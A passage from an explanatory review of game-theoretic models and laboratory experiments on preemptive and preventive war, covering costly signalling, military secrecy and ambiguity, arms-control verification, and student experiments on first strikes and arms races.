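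The payoffs from the first table show how large such a gesture must be. A security-seeker gets 10 from peace, and a greedy state gets 5 from surprising a trusting rival. Either type gets 0 from the war that follows if the rival doesn't trust it. If the gesture lowers the sender's payoff by 6, a security-seeker still gains by making it, ending with 4, but a greedy state would end with −1. The rival can therefore safely trust any state that makes the gesture. If it lowered the payoff by only 3, a greedy state would make it too, and the rival couldn't tell the two types apart.

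The larger the first-strike advantage, the more a state must give up to show that it only wants security. If a successful surprise attack were worth 12 to the greedy state, a security-seeker's gesture would have to sacrifice more than 12 to keep the greedy state from copying it, and no security-seeker would give up that much for a peace worth 10. The best gestures avoid this problem because an aggressor loses more by making them than anyone else does. Scrapping the bombers needed for a surprise attack might lose a security-seeker 2 in insurance, but it would make the surprise worthless. Under mutually assured destruction, an attacker gains nothing from being trusted, so a state doesn't need to make a large sacrifice to show that it won't launch a first strike.

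A rival's response also affects whether a gesture is honest. A rising state has a motive to appear cooperative until it is strong enough to stop pretending. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that can't tell whether a rising one has compatible goals. If the declining state continues a limited policy of containment, the rising state gains less from false cooperation, so its cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. In this model, the evidence is good enough to avert a preventive war even when the shift in power is large, but containment also causes some rivalry between states whose goals are compatible.

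### Hidden strength

According to Baliga and Sjöström's survey, if both sides know the balance of power, a mediator can always propose a peaceful division that both prefer to war, with each side's share in proportion to its strength. This remains true if they hide how much they dislike war, but not if they hide weapons.

Suppose each side is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only it knows which. A strong side beats a weak one 80 per cent of the time, equal sides each win half the time, and war costs each side 0.05 of the prize. A strong side that doesn't know its opponent's strength expects to win 65 per cent of the time, so war is worth 0.60 to it. If a bargaining procedure always ended in peace, a weak side could say whatever a strong side would say and collect the same share. Each side would therefore have to receive the same amount on average whether it was strong or weak. At least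 one of the two sides would get no more than half the prize, and if that side were strong, it would rather fight.

This holds even when a court could enforce the treaty and there is no first-strike advantage. A bargaining procedure can give strong sides more only if claiming to be strong carries some risk of war, because otherwise every weak side would make the claim. The survey concludes that, in the general case, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace. Making strength visible would remove this obstacle, because the two sides could then divide the prize according to their strength.

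States may themselves create uncertainty about their military strength. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) start with two states that have no private information. Both invest in military capacity, then bargain, and go to war if bargaining fails. Across a large class of such models, they find that each state has an incentive to keep the other uncertain about its exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

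In an invented example, state A can arm secretly, which lowers its payoff by 1. State B can then concede something worth 4 or challenge A. If A has armed, a challenge leads to a war that adds 2 to A's payoff and takes 10 from B's. If A hasn't armed, it backs down and both get nothing. B would concede if it were sure that A had armed, in which case A would have done better not to arm, but B would issue a challenge if it were sure that A hadn't, and then A would have done better to arm. In the only equilibrium, A arms 40 per cent of the time and B challenges half the time, so war breaks out 20 per cent of the time.

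If B could see A's weapons, A would always arm and B would always concede, so visibility would prevent war but increase arming. Meirowitz and Sartori think their result explains why governments spend so much on military secrecy and so often disagree about who is stronger.

A strong state could reduce the danger by proving what it has. Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, points out that soldiers and leaders have often found ways to do this without giving up much. During difficult negotiations in 1887, Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador a copy of Germany's secret treaty with Austria. Sharing it did little to weaken Germany, because an ally is still bound to help after an enemy has read the treaty.

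Many weapons lose their value once the enemy knows about them. Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long have studied how states choose whether to conceal or reveal such weapons. A simple calculation illustrates the choice. Suppose a war would do a state 100 units of harm, a secret weapon would reduce that harm by 10, and the chance of war is 20 per cent. Revealing the weapon lets the rival devise a complete defence against it, so the state loses an expected benefit of 0.2 × 10, or 2. If revealing it also cuts the chance of war to 10 per cent, the expected harm from war falls by 0.1 × 100, or 10, and the state should reveal the weapon. If the chance of war falls only to 19 per cent, the gain is 1, and the state should keep the weapon secret. Secrecy is therefore best for weapons that would be useful in war but would do little to deter it if revealed, or that a warned enemy could easily counter.

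### Feigning weakness

A weak side has a reason to exaggerate its strength, since a stronger opponent gets a better deal. A strong side wants its rival to believe in its strength while they are bargaining, but to doubt it if they fight. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) shows that a strong side may resolve this dilemma by sometimes imitating a weak one.

In his model, the first player knows whether it is strong or weak and demands a share of a prize. The second player, which doesn't know, can accept or fight. If it chooses to fight, it also decides whether to pay for extra forces, which are worth their cost only against a strong opponent.

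Suppose a strong first player wins 90 per cent of the time against an unprepared opponent and 70 per cent of the time against a prepared one. For a weak first player, the figures are 30 and 25 per cent. War lowers each side's payoff by 0.05 of the prize, and extra forces lower the second player's by 0.08. The second player initially believes there is a 30 per cent chance that the first player is strong. The next table describes one equilibrium.

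| Demand | Who makes it | Chance of war | Does the opponent prepare? | Value to a strong player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83% of the prize | Only strong players | 94% | Yes | 0.66 |
| 47% of the prize | Weak players, and strong players 58% of the time | 50% | No | 0.66 |

The large demand proves strength because it carries such a high risk of war that no weak player would make it. A strong player would rather fight a prepared opponent than have the modest demand accepted. It makes the modest demand in the hope that its opponent will refuse and go to war unprepared. It can't do this every time, because the opponent would then become suspicious enough to arm after a modest demand. In the example, a strong player can make the modest demand at most 58 per cent of the time without causing the opponent to arm.

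If the second player could observe strength directly, it would concede up to 83 per cent to a strong opponent and 35 per cent to a weak one, and neither would need to fight. The strong opponent would prefer that to the 0.66 it otherwise gets, but it can't reveal its strength without giving the second player time to prepare.

Slantchev finds, counterintuitively, that feints become less common as surprise becomes more valuable. An opponent that stands to lose more by being unprepared takes precautions even when it thinks a strong enemy is unlikely, so the strong side gains less by pretending to be weak.

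Slantchev uses the model to explain China's behaviour in Korea in 1950. American leaders wanted to know whether China would intervene if United Nations forces advanced through North Korea. They saw few of the preparations that a serious intervention would require, and in late November their commanders believed that at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" had crossed the border, when in fact more than 300,000 soldiers had. The Chinese troops had marched over mountain roads and hidden by day, with orders to stand still if an aircraft appeared. Schelling was puzzled that China had given up any chance of deterring the advance in order to achieve tactical surprise. In Slantchev's account, a visible build-up might have stopped the Americans, but it might also have exposed the Chinese army to destruction from the air before it could fight.

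The explanation assumes that Chinese leaders would have preferred deterrence to war, but some historians think they wanted to fight. If they did, they had no reason to reveal their preparations, and their secrecy can be explained without a special theory. Either way, the absence of visible preparations was poor evidence of weakness.

A state that wants to prove its resolve can send two kinds of costly signal. Slantchev distinguishes *sinking costs*, or taking on costs that the state bears whatever happens, from *tying hands*, or making it worse for the state to back down later. Paying for a large military exercise sinks costs, while a public promise to defend an ally ties a leader's hands. Moving an army to the border can do both, but it also improves the army's chances in a war. Where the first striker wins, that improvement may give a rival a reason to attack before the move is complete.

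### Secret weapons programmes

The preventive wars in the previous section began because a rising state couldn't credibly promise to behave well later. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that large and rapid shifts in power usually come from a decision to build weapons, which a rival may be able to deter, rather than from economic growth. In their model, peace prevails if the rival can see the decision perfectly, because the state knows that building would bring a preventive attack. If investments may escape detection, the state is tempted to finish them in secret before its rival can stop it. The rival, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is building weapons.

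A simplified version shows how much detection is needed for deterrence. A state loses 3 by running a secret programme and gains 10 if the programme succeeds. A preventive strike stops any programme, and the state that is struck loses 10. The rival loses 1 if it strikes and 4 if it lets a programme succeed, so it strikes if it is more than 25 per cent sure that a programme exists.

| Chance of detecting a programme | How often the state arms | How often the rival strikes after seeing nothing |
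|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 63% |
| 30% | 32% | 25% |
| 35% or more | Never | Never |

In the first two rows, three quarters of the strikes without evidence hit a state that isn't building anything. Better detection reduces these strikes, and once the chance of detection passes 35 per cent, both the strikes and the programmes end. This modest chance is enough because the punishment is severe. In the second row, however, the partial improvement in detection makes secret arming slightly more common, because a rival that finds nothing has better reason to believe that there is no programme. The state can therefore arm a little more often before the rival's suspicion reaches 25 per cent.

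Uncertainty about future power can also restrain states, because a government that isn't sure its rival will overtake it has a weaker reason to fight now. The usual models of preventive war assume that leaders know how the balance of power will change. In *Peaceful Uncertainty*, states instead estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but fewer than the standard models predict.

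### Deliberate ambiguity

Transparency doesn't always build trust. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) describes conditions under which a state and its rival both prefer that the state not be inspected, even if it has nothing to hide. In the model, inspectors never make mistakes and cost almost nothing, so the practical difficulty of inspections doesn't explain this preference.

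A big power faces a small one that may start a secret weapons programme, which might fail. Only the big power knows which of three types it is. Doves never attack, hawks always do, and opportunists attack only if they think the small power is probably unarmed. Only the small power knows whether it has weapons and whether it is "crazy", meaning that it might share them with terrorists.

If inspections always reveal the truth, an unarmed small power is exposed to every opportunist, so it always starts a weapons programme. If nobody ever inspects, the possibility that the small power is armed gives it some protection. Baliga and Sjöström call this "deterrence by doubt" and show that it can replace real weapons. Even a small power that has weapons doesn't reveal them, because doing so would make the big power suspect that it was the crazy type.

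Ambiguity can reduce the spread of weapons and still increase the number of wars. In an invented example that meets the model's conditions, 29 per cent of big powers are doves, 5 per cent are hawks and the rest are opportunists. Weapons programmes succeed half the time. With full disclosure, the small power ends up armed 50 per cent of the time. With full ambiguity, this falls to about 20 per cent, and every type of big power is better off. But the big power attacks 60 per cent of the time instead of 38 per cent, because some opportunists risk attacking a small power they would have left alone if they had known it was armed.

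If programmes are cheap enough that the small power usually starts one anyway, ambiguity does little good. Opportunists then prefer inspections, while hawks and doves still want ambiguity because they have no use for the information. This makes another kind of cheap talk possible, in which opportunists send a tough message that leads to inspections, and hawks and doves send a conciliatory one that doesn't. The tough message always increases the risk that the small power will arm.

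The paper's main case is Saddam Hussein, who had weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s but not at the end of the decade, and was ambiguous about them in both periods. He told his inner circle that Iraq had no such weapons but refused to remove the doubts of others, because he thought the truth would encourage his enemies to attack. The later invasion is consistent with the model, which allows for opportunists who attack despite the doubt, but it shows how dangerous ambiguity can be. Israel's silence about its nuclear weapons may instead be meant to deter enemies without inviting sanctions or a regional arms race.

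A nation can have more reason to keep its military strength ambiguous when it has a second enemy. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* (Hummel 2015) considers a nation with one rival that would attack it if it were weak and another that would preempt if it were becoming strong. Suppose each rival attacks only if it is at least 60 per cent sure of the condition that would provoke it. If both think weakness and strength equally likely, neither attacks. Proof that would deter one rival would provoke the other. Hummel finds that ambiguity depends on how hawkish the rivals are and how accurate their intelligence is, so better spying could lead to an attack.

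Transparency prevents arming in Debs and Monteiro's model but causes it in Baliga and Sjöström's, because the models make different assumptions about what becomes visible and what happens to an unarmed state. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the rival can see the decision to build weapons and can attack before they are ready, and a state that doesn't build is safe. In Baliga and Sjöström's, inspectors see only finished weapons, and a state without them risks attack. Transparency discourages a weapons programme only if it also makes a state without one safer.

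Work by Ward and colleagues suggests why information can harm even the side that receives it. They prove that truthful signals are best for the recipient if the sender can affect the recipient only through the recipient's own decisions. A rival that can build weapons doesn't meet this condition. Knowing more helps the big power decide whether to attack, but expecting to be seen also changes what the small power builds.

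### Inspections that help an attacker

An arms treaty usually requires each side to see whether the other is complying. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this requirement is the main reason states so seldom agree to control arms, even though arming is so costly. Monitoring has to show enough to prove compliance without showing so much that it threatens the monitored state's security, and often no level of monitoring does both.

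Suppose a state has 100 military sites. Its rival will sign a treaty only if inspectors can visit at least 40, because cheating would otherwise be too easy. But once inspectors have seen more than 30, the rival knows where to find enough of the state's missiles for a disarming strike. No number of visits satisfies both sides, so they go on arming even though both would gain from a treaty and both may be sincere. In this model, the state knows what it has built, but its rival knows only what monitoring reveals. More visibility helps until it starts to reveal targets. An extension in which both sides can arm gives the same main results.

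Secure retaliatory forces make more treaties possible. If the state's missiles were on submarines at sea, inspectors could visit all 100 sites without learning where to aim. A state with vulnerable forces has more to gain from a treaty that reduces the danger of surprise attack, but it can safely show inspectors less.

Inspections can be designed to confirm how many weapons a state has without revealing where they will be later. If a state moved 20 missiles among 200 shelters, inspectors could open every shelter on one day, confirm the number and leave. The state would then move the missiles again. An attacker with 100 perfect missiles could hit only half of the shelters, and its chance of destroying all 20 missiles would be less than one in a million. If the inspectors' information were still current, the attacker would need only 20 missiles.

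In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first printed in 1960, Schelling (2005) makes a related argument for protecting some secrets by agreement. If both sides wanted to keep missiles safe on railway trains, they could jointly give up the surveillance methods that would find them. They could also ban the tests that would show an attacker how well its warheads worked against underground silos. But they might also exchange sites for radar stations on each other's soil, to give both more warning of an attack. Schelling thought reconnaissance satellites would be welcome if they mainly warned a defender, but not if they mainly supplied targets to an attacker, and he expected the answer to change as technology improved.

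He also thought that rivals could cooperate without trusting each other, and might do better if they admitted their distrust. His example was the pause in nuclear testing under way as he wrote. There was no formal agreement and neither side had a right to inspect the other, but each probably expected that if it resumed testing, the other would too. This kind of restraint avoids Coe and Vaynman's problem if each side can detect violations from a distance and missing a small one wouldn't be fatal.

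Technology with civilian uses makes inspections harder to design. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states want to limit the military uses without losing the civilian ones. If the two uses look alike from outside, an inspector has to examine what a facility is doing, not just confirm that it exists, and so is likely to learn more of its secrets.

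Political change may sometimes make a state more willing to accept the risk. According to the New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty after a change of leader or during social unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible. The book also tries to explain why some agreements include intrusive verification while others require very little transparency.

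### Szilard's spies

The physicist Leo Szilard suggested that a state might want to give foreign spies immunity. Thomas C. Schelling's *Strategy of Conflict* argues that spies may be the only way an enemy can get persuasive evidence that the state is not preparing a surprise attack. A state can issue an official denial whether or not it is true, but a spy works for the other side and has no reason to repeat a comforting lie.

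Suppose an enemy thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a state is preparing to attack, and its spies would have an 80 per cent chance of noticing if it were. If they find nothing, the enemy's estimate falls to about 2 per cent. If the state has learned to fool them, so that they would have only a 40 per cent chance of noticing, the estimate falls only to about 6 per cent. The spies are therefore most useful to a peaceful host if it leaves them alone and can't control what they see. Schelling noted in his 1960 essay that ancient despots who distrusted each other exchanged spies for a similar reason.

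Immunity for spies makes most sense for a state whose own weapons are safe from attack and whose rival fears a surprise attack. A spy who reports that the host's troops are on leave makes both sides safer, but one who reports a submarine's patrol route can undermine the host's ability to retaliate, even if the host plans no attack.

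## Laboratory experiments with people

Most of the models above assume that players calculate correctly and expect their rivals to do the same. Economists, psychologists and political scientists have tested how people behave by paying volunteers to play small games in which one player can disable another. The stakes are a few dollars, but unlike historians, experimenters can change one condition at a time. For example, they can take away one player's weapon and see whether the other still attacks.

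### Attacks that profit nobody

In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) introduced a game in which a player who attacks a peaceful opponent always loses money. Two strangers each receive 1,500 yen and can press a button on a screen within one minute. If neither presses it, both keep their money. Whoever presses first pays 100 yen, destroys 1,000 yen of the other's money and disables the other's button.

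Half of the participants attacked when both members of a pair had a working button. In another version, only one member had a working button, and only 1 of 26 people used it. Spite was a possible motive in both versions, because a successful attacker finishes 900 yen ahead of the victim, but fear was a possible motive only in the first, where the other player could also attack. The result resembles the Hobbesian trap, in which a few people who would attack anyone lead many others to attack out of fear, although the samples were too small to measure the effect precisely.

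Two later experiments used the same game with smaller sums. In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (2016), Mifune, Hizen and colleagues gave each player 500 yen, and an attack destroyed 400 yen of the other player's money. In *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi gave each player 1,000 yen, and an attack destroyed 500. The next table shows all three experiments in the notation used earlier. W is calculated on the assumption that when both players attack, each is equally likely to be faster.

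| Experiment | P | F | W | S | Attacking pays if the rival's chance of attacking is above | Share who attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1,500 | 1,400 | 950 | 500 | 18% | 50%, and 30% in a second study |
| 2016, one against one | 500 | 400 | 250 | 100 | 40% | 42% |
| 2017 | 1,000 | 900 | 700 | 500 | 33% | 19% |

All three games are stag hunts in which the preemptive incentive, W − S, is larger than the 100 yen that a player loses by attacking a peaceful rival. By Chassang and Padró i Miquel's test for strategic risk, everyone should therefore attack. If players always chose the outcome that both prefer, as Schelling assumed, nobody would attack. The actual attack rates lie between these predictions, which fits better with models in which players differ in ways their rivals can't see.

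Given how participants behaved in the 2013 experiment, attacking was the better choice for anyone who cared only about money, although the experimenters describe the fear in this game as unfounded because no player has a good reason to expect an attack. Attacking made almost no difference to a player's expected money in 2016 and reduced it in 2017. People also attacked more often in 2016 than in 2017, even though they needed a stronger suspicion to justify it in 2016. Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi suggest that people attack more when they have more to lose. This is plausible, since an attack destroyed four fifths of the victim's money in 2016, two thirds in 2013 and half in 2017, but none of these experiments tested more than one size of loss.

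The 176 participants in the 2017 experiment, all students in Japan, also answered questions about their motives. Attackers rated their worry about a faster opponent at 5.5 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.7 for the rest. Only 5 of the 34 attackers said that a successful attack would satisfy them more than mutual restraint. People may describe an attack as self-defence afterwards, so the version with one working button is better evidence of fear than these answers. Thirty per cent of men attacked, compared with 5 per cent of women, but the 2013 studies had found no significant difference between the sexes.

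### Groups and nations

In the 2017 experiment, the experimenters first sorted participants into groups by whether they chose paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. The share who attacked was 19.3 per cent whether the opponent was from their own group or the other one. Simunovic and colleagues had also found almost no difference: 29 per cent attacked members of their own group and 32 per cent attacked members of the other. A group label alone therefore doesn't seem to make people fear an opponent.

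An opponent's nationality can affect how often people attack. In *How Defensive Aggression Contributes to Great Power Conflict*, Gries reports that Chinese and Japanese students attacked each other and Americans more often than their compatriots. He then showed 127 American adults real television interviews about economic ties between the United States and China. A positive portrayal reduced attacks on Chinese players, and a negative one increased them. The payoffs didn't depend on which interview people watched, so the interviews must have worked by changing how people saw their opponents.

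To study group decisions, Mifune and colleagues had 399 students play either alone or in teams of three. Everyone had five minutes to decide, and teams could talk privately during that time. Each person faced the same payoffs in every condition, so the models above give no reason to expect individuals and teams to act differently.

| Who decides | Opponent | Share who attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Individual | 42% |
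| Individual | Team of three | 34% |
| Team of three | Individual | 72% |
| Team of three | Team of three | 44% |

These percentages follow from the test statistics that Mifune and colleagues report for 50 decisions in each condition. They had expected people to fear teams and attack them most, but found that teams facing individuals attacked most. One possible reason is that a team would lose more from being attacked (1,200 yen) than an individual would (400 yen). Another is that the teams expected a lone opponent to be frightened and therefore likely to attack, which would be a simple form of Schelling's regress of suspicion. If so, they misjudged their opponents, because individuals facing a team attacked least.

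Fear alone may not lead people to attack. In *Preemptive Strikes or not*, Song (2023) found that people playing a group version of the game felt intense fear and hope when they faced a potential threat, but that their preemptive behaviour didn't change. Their expectations about what the opponent would do may have mattered more than their feelings, though the experiment doesn't establish that.

### A threat that lasts many rounds

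Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, examined a longer confrontation than the preemptive strike game, in which the danger is over within a minute. Two players build up earnings over many rounds, and either can "deactivate" the other in any round. The victim loses everything earned so far, earns much less from then on and can't strike back. The attacker gains no money but is safe for the rest of the game.

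Abbink and de Haan used four treatments to separate spite, fear of another player's spite, and trust. They found no pure spite but a strong fear of it. Abbink later reported that this fear led up to 80 per cent of participants to strike. Mutual trust could reduce the hostility considerably.

Powell's reasoning, which works back from the last move, implies that players who care only about money should never strike in this game. The participants' behaviour suggests that this restraint breaks down easily when people doubt one another's motives. Schelling's version, in which the risk of an irrational attack accumulates from turn to turn, describes their behaviour better.

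### An arms race in the laboratory

In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) added weapons to this game. They recruited 228 students at Monash University in Australia and kept each pair together for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, a player earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 from a lottery and could spend AU$1 on one "rocket" that became usable in the next round. In any of the 13 rounds, a player could also pay AU$1.50 to strike.

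A strike disabled only the player with fewer rockets, even if that player had launched it. If the two had equal numbers, a strike disabled both, as under mutually assured destruction. A disabled player lost all past lottery earnings and received only a tenth of later ones.

In theory nobody should buy a rocket or strike, because a strike never earns money. The experimenters ran four versions. In Base, both players started with no rockets and could see each other's stock. In Hidden, they could see only their own. In Asymmetry, both stocks were visible but one player started with half a rocket, so their stocks could never be equal. Trade was the same as Asymmetry, except that the players could also bargain over AU$7 each round.

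| Treatment | Pairs | Pairs in which somebody struck | Average spending on rockets per player | The same in pairs without a strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 29 | 13 (45%) | AU$7.22 | AU$10.38 |
| Hidden | 29 | 3 (10%) | AU$7.60 | AU$7.96 |
| Asymmetry | 30 | 21 (70%) | AU$2.43 | AU$3.17 |
| Trade | 26 | 7 (27%) | AU$3.27 | AU$3.63 |

Mutual destruction worked as a deterrent in Base. In 12 pairs, both players bought a rocket in every round, so neither was ever ahead, and nobody struck. In the other 17 pairs, one player fell behind at some point. The leader struck in 13 of these pairs, and in nine of those 13 struck as soon as the lead appeared.

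In pairs that kept the peace by matching each other's rockets, each player spent AU$12 on them, in an experiment that paid AU$31.50 on average. This expense may help to explain why six of the 13 strikes came in the second round, when a strike cost AU$1.50 and keeping up with a determined rival could cost another AU$11. States have the same motive to strike in Powell's model of costly deterrence, because fighting once can cost less than arming indefinitely. However, 82 per cent of those who bought rockets in Base and Hidden mentioned insurance or security when asked why, and fewer than 5 per cent said they wanted to disable the other player.

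### Why hiding the arsenals reduced attacks

Strikes were less than a quarter as common in Hidden as in Base, even though players bought about as many rockets. In 16 of the Hidden pairs, one player had more rockets at some point but didn't know it, so all 16 pairs stayed at peace. All three strikes in Hidden were between players with equal numbers of rockets, and each strike disabled both players. One was a mistake in the first round, and the other two were in pairs where both players had bought a rocket at every opportunity.

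Suppose a player will keep AU$30 if nobody strikes, will lose all of it if disabled, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the rival will strike later. Waiting is then worth AU$27 on average. If the player can see that they are ahead, striking is better because they keep AU$28.50. If they can't see the rival's stock, they would have to be 95 per cent sure of being ahead for striking to be better. Even a player who has bought a rocket every round can't be that sure, because the rival may have done the same.

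A player who can see their lead in Base also knows that the rival can catch up next round and may then move ahead, so this may be the only safe moment to strike. In Hidden, players don't notice when they have that chance.

The result supports Baliga and Sjöström's idea of deterrence by doubt, in which the possibility that a state has weapons is enough to protect it. In their model, secrecy can also reduce arming, but the evidence for this is weaker. Overall spending was almost the same in both treatments. Among pairs without a strike, spending was lower in Hidden than in Base, but the Base pairs without a strike were mostly those that had armed most consistently, so the comparison is not fair.

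Meirowitz and Sartori, by contrast, found that secrecy about weapons leads to war. In models like theirs, a state gains something by challenging an unarmed rival, so the risk is sometimes worth taking. In the experiment, a player who guesses correctly gains only safety, while a wrong guess is ruinous. Hidden arsenals should therefore preserve peace better when attackers are motivated by fear than when they are motivated by greed. The experiment also compared only complete openness and complete secrecy. Real governments usually have partial information, which might reveal just enough to tempt them to attack.

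### Small leads, large leads and trade

A permanent imbalance made war more likely and arming less common. In 9 of the 30 Asymmetry pairs, the player with the extra half rocket struck in the first round. In eight more pairs that player struck later, five times after the weaker player had bought at least one rocket. In four other pairs, the stronger player neither armed nor struck at first, and the weaker player overtook and disabled them.

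The size of the gap mattered as much as its existence. In 15 of the 21 pairs with a strike, the players were only half a rocket apart when one struck, while 7 of the 9 peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets. A player who leads by half a rocket can fall behind after one purchase by the rival, but a player who leads by one and a half can wait to see what the rival does and still be ahead. This agrees with Chassang and Padró i Miquel's result that a large imbalance can be safer than a small one, because the weaker side can't gain much by moving first.

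Retaliation in the experiment requires much closer parity than a real second strike does. A player who is half a rocket behind can't retaliate at all, but a country with fewer submarines than its rival may still be able to destroy that rival after being attacked. The 70 per cent strike rate is therefore evidence of the danger when a slightly stronger enemy could disarm the other side, but it is little evidence about unequal forces that would both survive an attack.

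In Trade, if the players' demands added up to no more than AU$7, each received what they asked for instead of their lottery winnings. They almost always agreed, usually on AU$3.50 each, which was between AU$0.10 and AU$1.80 more than the lottery paid. A strike ended this arrangement permanently. In the models' terms, trade raised the value of peace without raising the value of a first strike. Strikes fell from 70 to 27 per cent.

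Higher earnings may not be the whole explanation. Abbink and colleagues think that successful bargaining also built trust, and in four of the peaceful pairs neither player bought a rocket. Failed bargaining may have reduced trust. In the peaceful pairs, 4 of 228 attempts to divide the money failed, compared with 3 of 17 in the pairs that ended in a strike, but these numbers are too small to show whether it did.

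### Rising and declining players

The same three economists, Abbink, Dong and Huang, tested preventive war separately in *Preventive Wars* (2022). Only the declining player could start a war, which ruled out fear of being attacked as a motive. In each of two stages, a rising player offered the declining player a share of 10 tokens. The declining player could accept or fight for all 20. War cost each side 5 tokens, and the declining player's chance of winning fell from 80 per cent in the first stage to 30 per cent in the second.

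Fighting at once is worth 0.8 × 20 − 5, or 11 tokens, to the declining player. The rising player can hand over at most 10 in the first stage and, once stronger, has no reason to give anything in the second, so theory predicts war. The experimenters varied these conditions with 470 students in Nanjing, China, who each played 20 rounds, with a new random partner every round except where noted in the table.

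| Treatment | Prediction | Wars in the first stage |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | War | 57% |
| Declining player starts with a 70% chance of winning | Peace | 41% |
| Rising player's second offer is binding | Peace | 44% |
| Players can chat for two minutes beforehand | War | 29% |
| Same partner in every round | War | 37% |
| War costs each side 9 | Peace | 27% |
| War costs each side 1 | War | 72% |

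Changing the size of the power shift, the cost of war or the ability to commit moved behaviour in the direction that Fearon's and Powell's theory predicts, but the predicted jump between certain war and certain peace didn't appear. When the rising player offered all 10 tokens, the declining player fought 47 per cent of the time in the baseline, 25 per cent when the shift in power was smaller and 8 per cent when war cost 9. Caution may partly explain this, because in the baseline accepting 10 tokens was safe, while war meant an 80 per cent chance of gaining 15 and a 20 per cent chance of losing 5.

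Binding offers helped less than the theory implies, partly because rising players offered less than the 11 tokens that would have made war unprofitable in 42 per cent of cases. Of these low offers, 60 per cent led to war. But even offers of 11 or more led to war 32 per cent of the time, so the inability to commit was not the only obstacle to peace.

Letting players chat freely cut the number of wars by about half. This effect is the hardest to reconcile with the models, because talking doesn't change what the rising player will want to do once it is stronger. In every treatment without binding offers, the rising player also announced a plan for the second stage, and the declining player ignored it. Chat seems to have worked by helping players agree on an equal division, either 10 tokens now and none later or 5 in each stage. Declining players rejected a first offer of 5 about two thirds of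 the time without chat and less than a third of the time with it. Agreeing on what was fair apparently made a promise more believable than an announcement alone did.

Abbink and colleagues cite an experiment by the political scientist Dustin Tingley in which preventive wars were more common when players gave the future more weight, as the earlier models suggested. In the Nanjing experiment, playing repeatedly with the same partner reduced preventive wars, but a war ended only the current round. The loser returned for the next one, so reciprocity could work, which it can't between Fearon's gunslingers.

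### Can peaceful players recognise each other?

Kydd's theory of reassurance holds that two peaceful states can always find a gesture large enough to be convincing but not too risky to make. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested this with 321 participants, mostly undergraduates at Purdue University. The computer secretly made each player either benign, with the payoffs of a stag hunt, or hostile, with those of a prisoner's dilemma. Players were paired and chose whether to cooperate in each of two rounds. In the second round, a benign player earned $1 from mutual cooperation and nothing from cooperating with someone who didn't. The first-round stakes ranged from one-fifth to twice the second-round stakes.

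Cooperating in the first round signals good intentions, and the higher the stakes, the more a hostile player gives up by not cheating. Fewer than 60 per cent of those who cooperated were benign when the stakes were lowest, compared with almost 85 per cent when they were highest. But few benign players dared to cooperate at the highest stakes. Benign pairs therefore did best when the first-round stakes were in the middle, as Kydd's model predicts.

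Benign pairs cooperated much less often than the model predicts. The model predicts that they will always cooperate in the second round under 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and initial trust. When Yoder and Haynes pooled all levels of trust, the cooperation rate peaked at just over 40 per cent. Even when players knew that two thirds of their opponents were benign, it never rose above 54 per cent. When only one third were benign, 60 to 80 per cent of benign pairs failed to cooperate even at middling stakes.

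Excessive pessimism explains some of this. When benign players would have done better to cooperate at the start, 43 per cent of them refused. Those who refused gained less confidence when their opponent cooperated, and they guessed the opponent's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those who cooperated. Benign players' suspicion also made cooperation less rewarding for other benign players. A government planning a conciliatory gesture should perhaps expect its rival to discount the gesture more heavily than a rational observer would.

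Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues (2014), in *On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict*, studied a repeated game in which the winner of a fight could take the loser's resources. Some groups stopped fighting altogether, often after a good deal of it. To stop, players first had to make themselves vulnerable and pass up the chance to plunder a defeated opponent. In both experiments, a player who trusted the wrong person could still play on, so neither shows whether people would take the same risk if a single betrayal could destroy them.

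### Small stakes, students and neutral words

Most of these experiments used university students playing for between a few dollars and a few tens of dollars. Small stakes could bias the results in either direction. Attacks could be too common in the laboratory because disabling a stranger's account is easier than killing millions of people. They could also be too rare, because people have less reason to strike first out of fear when they stand to lose AU$30 rather than a country.

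The effect of the neutral wording is also uncertain. Participants in the arms race bought "tokens" and "deactivated" each other, and the instructions for the 2017 preemptive strike game avoided words such as "attack" and "opponent". This keeps people from acting out what they think a war game requires, but it also removes the moral objection to war and any history between enemies, which Gries's results suggest can matter.

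Yoder and Haynes think that officials, who have more experience with such situations, might follow the theory more closely than students do. In that case, the students' low rates of cooperation would understate how much governments can cooperate. But governments also decide in committees, and the teams of three in Japan were the most aggressive players when they faced an individual.

The design of the games also limits what can be learned from them. In the first-strike game and the arms race, a strike earns nothing, so standard theory predicts no attacks. This makes them good tests of whether fear alone can cause violence, but they don't test what people would do if a successful surprise attack were worth more than peace. None of the strike games included false alarms. Only the arms race included retaliation, and it was automatic when the arsenals were equal, so no victim had to decide whether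 to strike back.

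## The historical record

About a fifth to a half of the people who played the preemptive strike game attacked a stranger who had nothing to gain by attacking them. Governments appear to have started very few wars out of fear of being attacked first. They have held back even when their rivals had little to retaliate with, so the threat of retaliation, which many people credit for this restraint, may not fully explain it.

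### Counting preemptive wars

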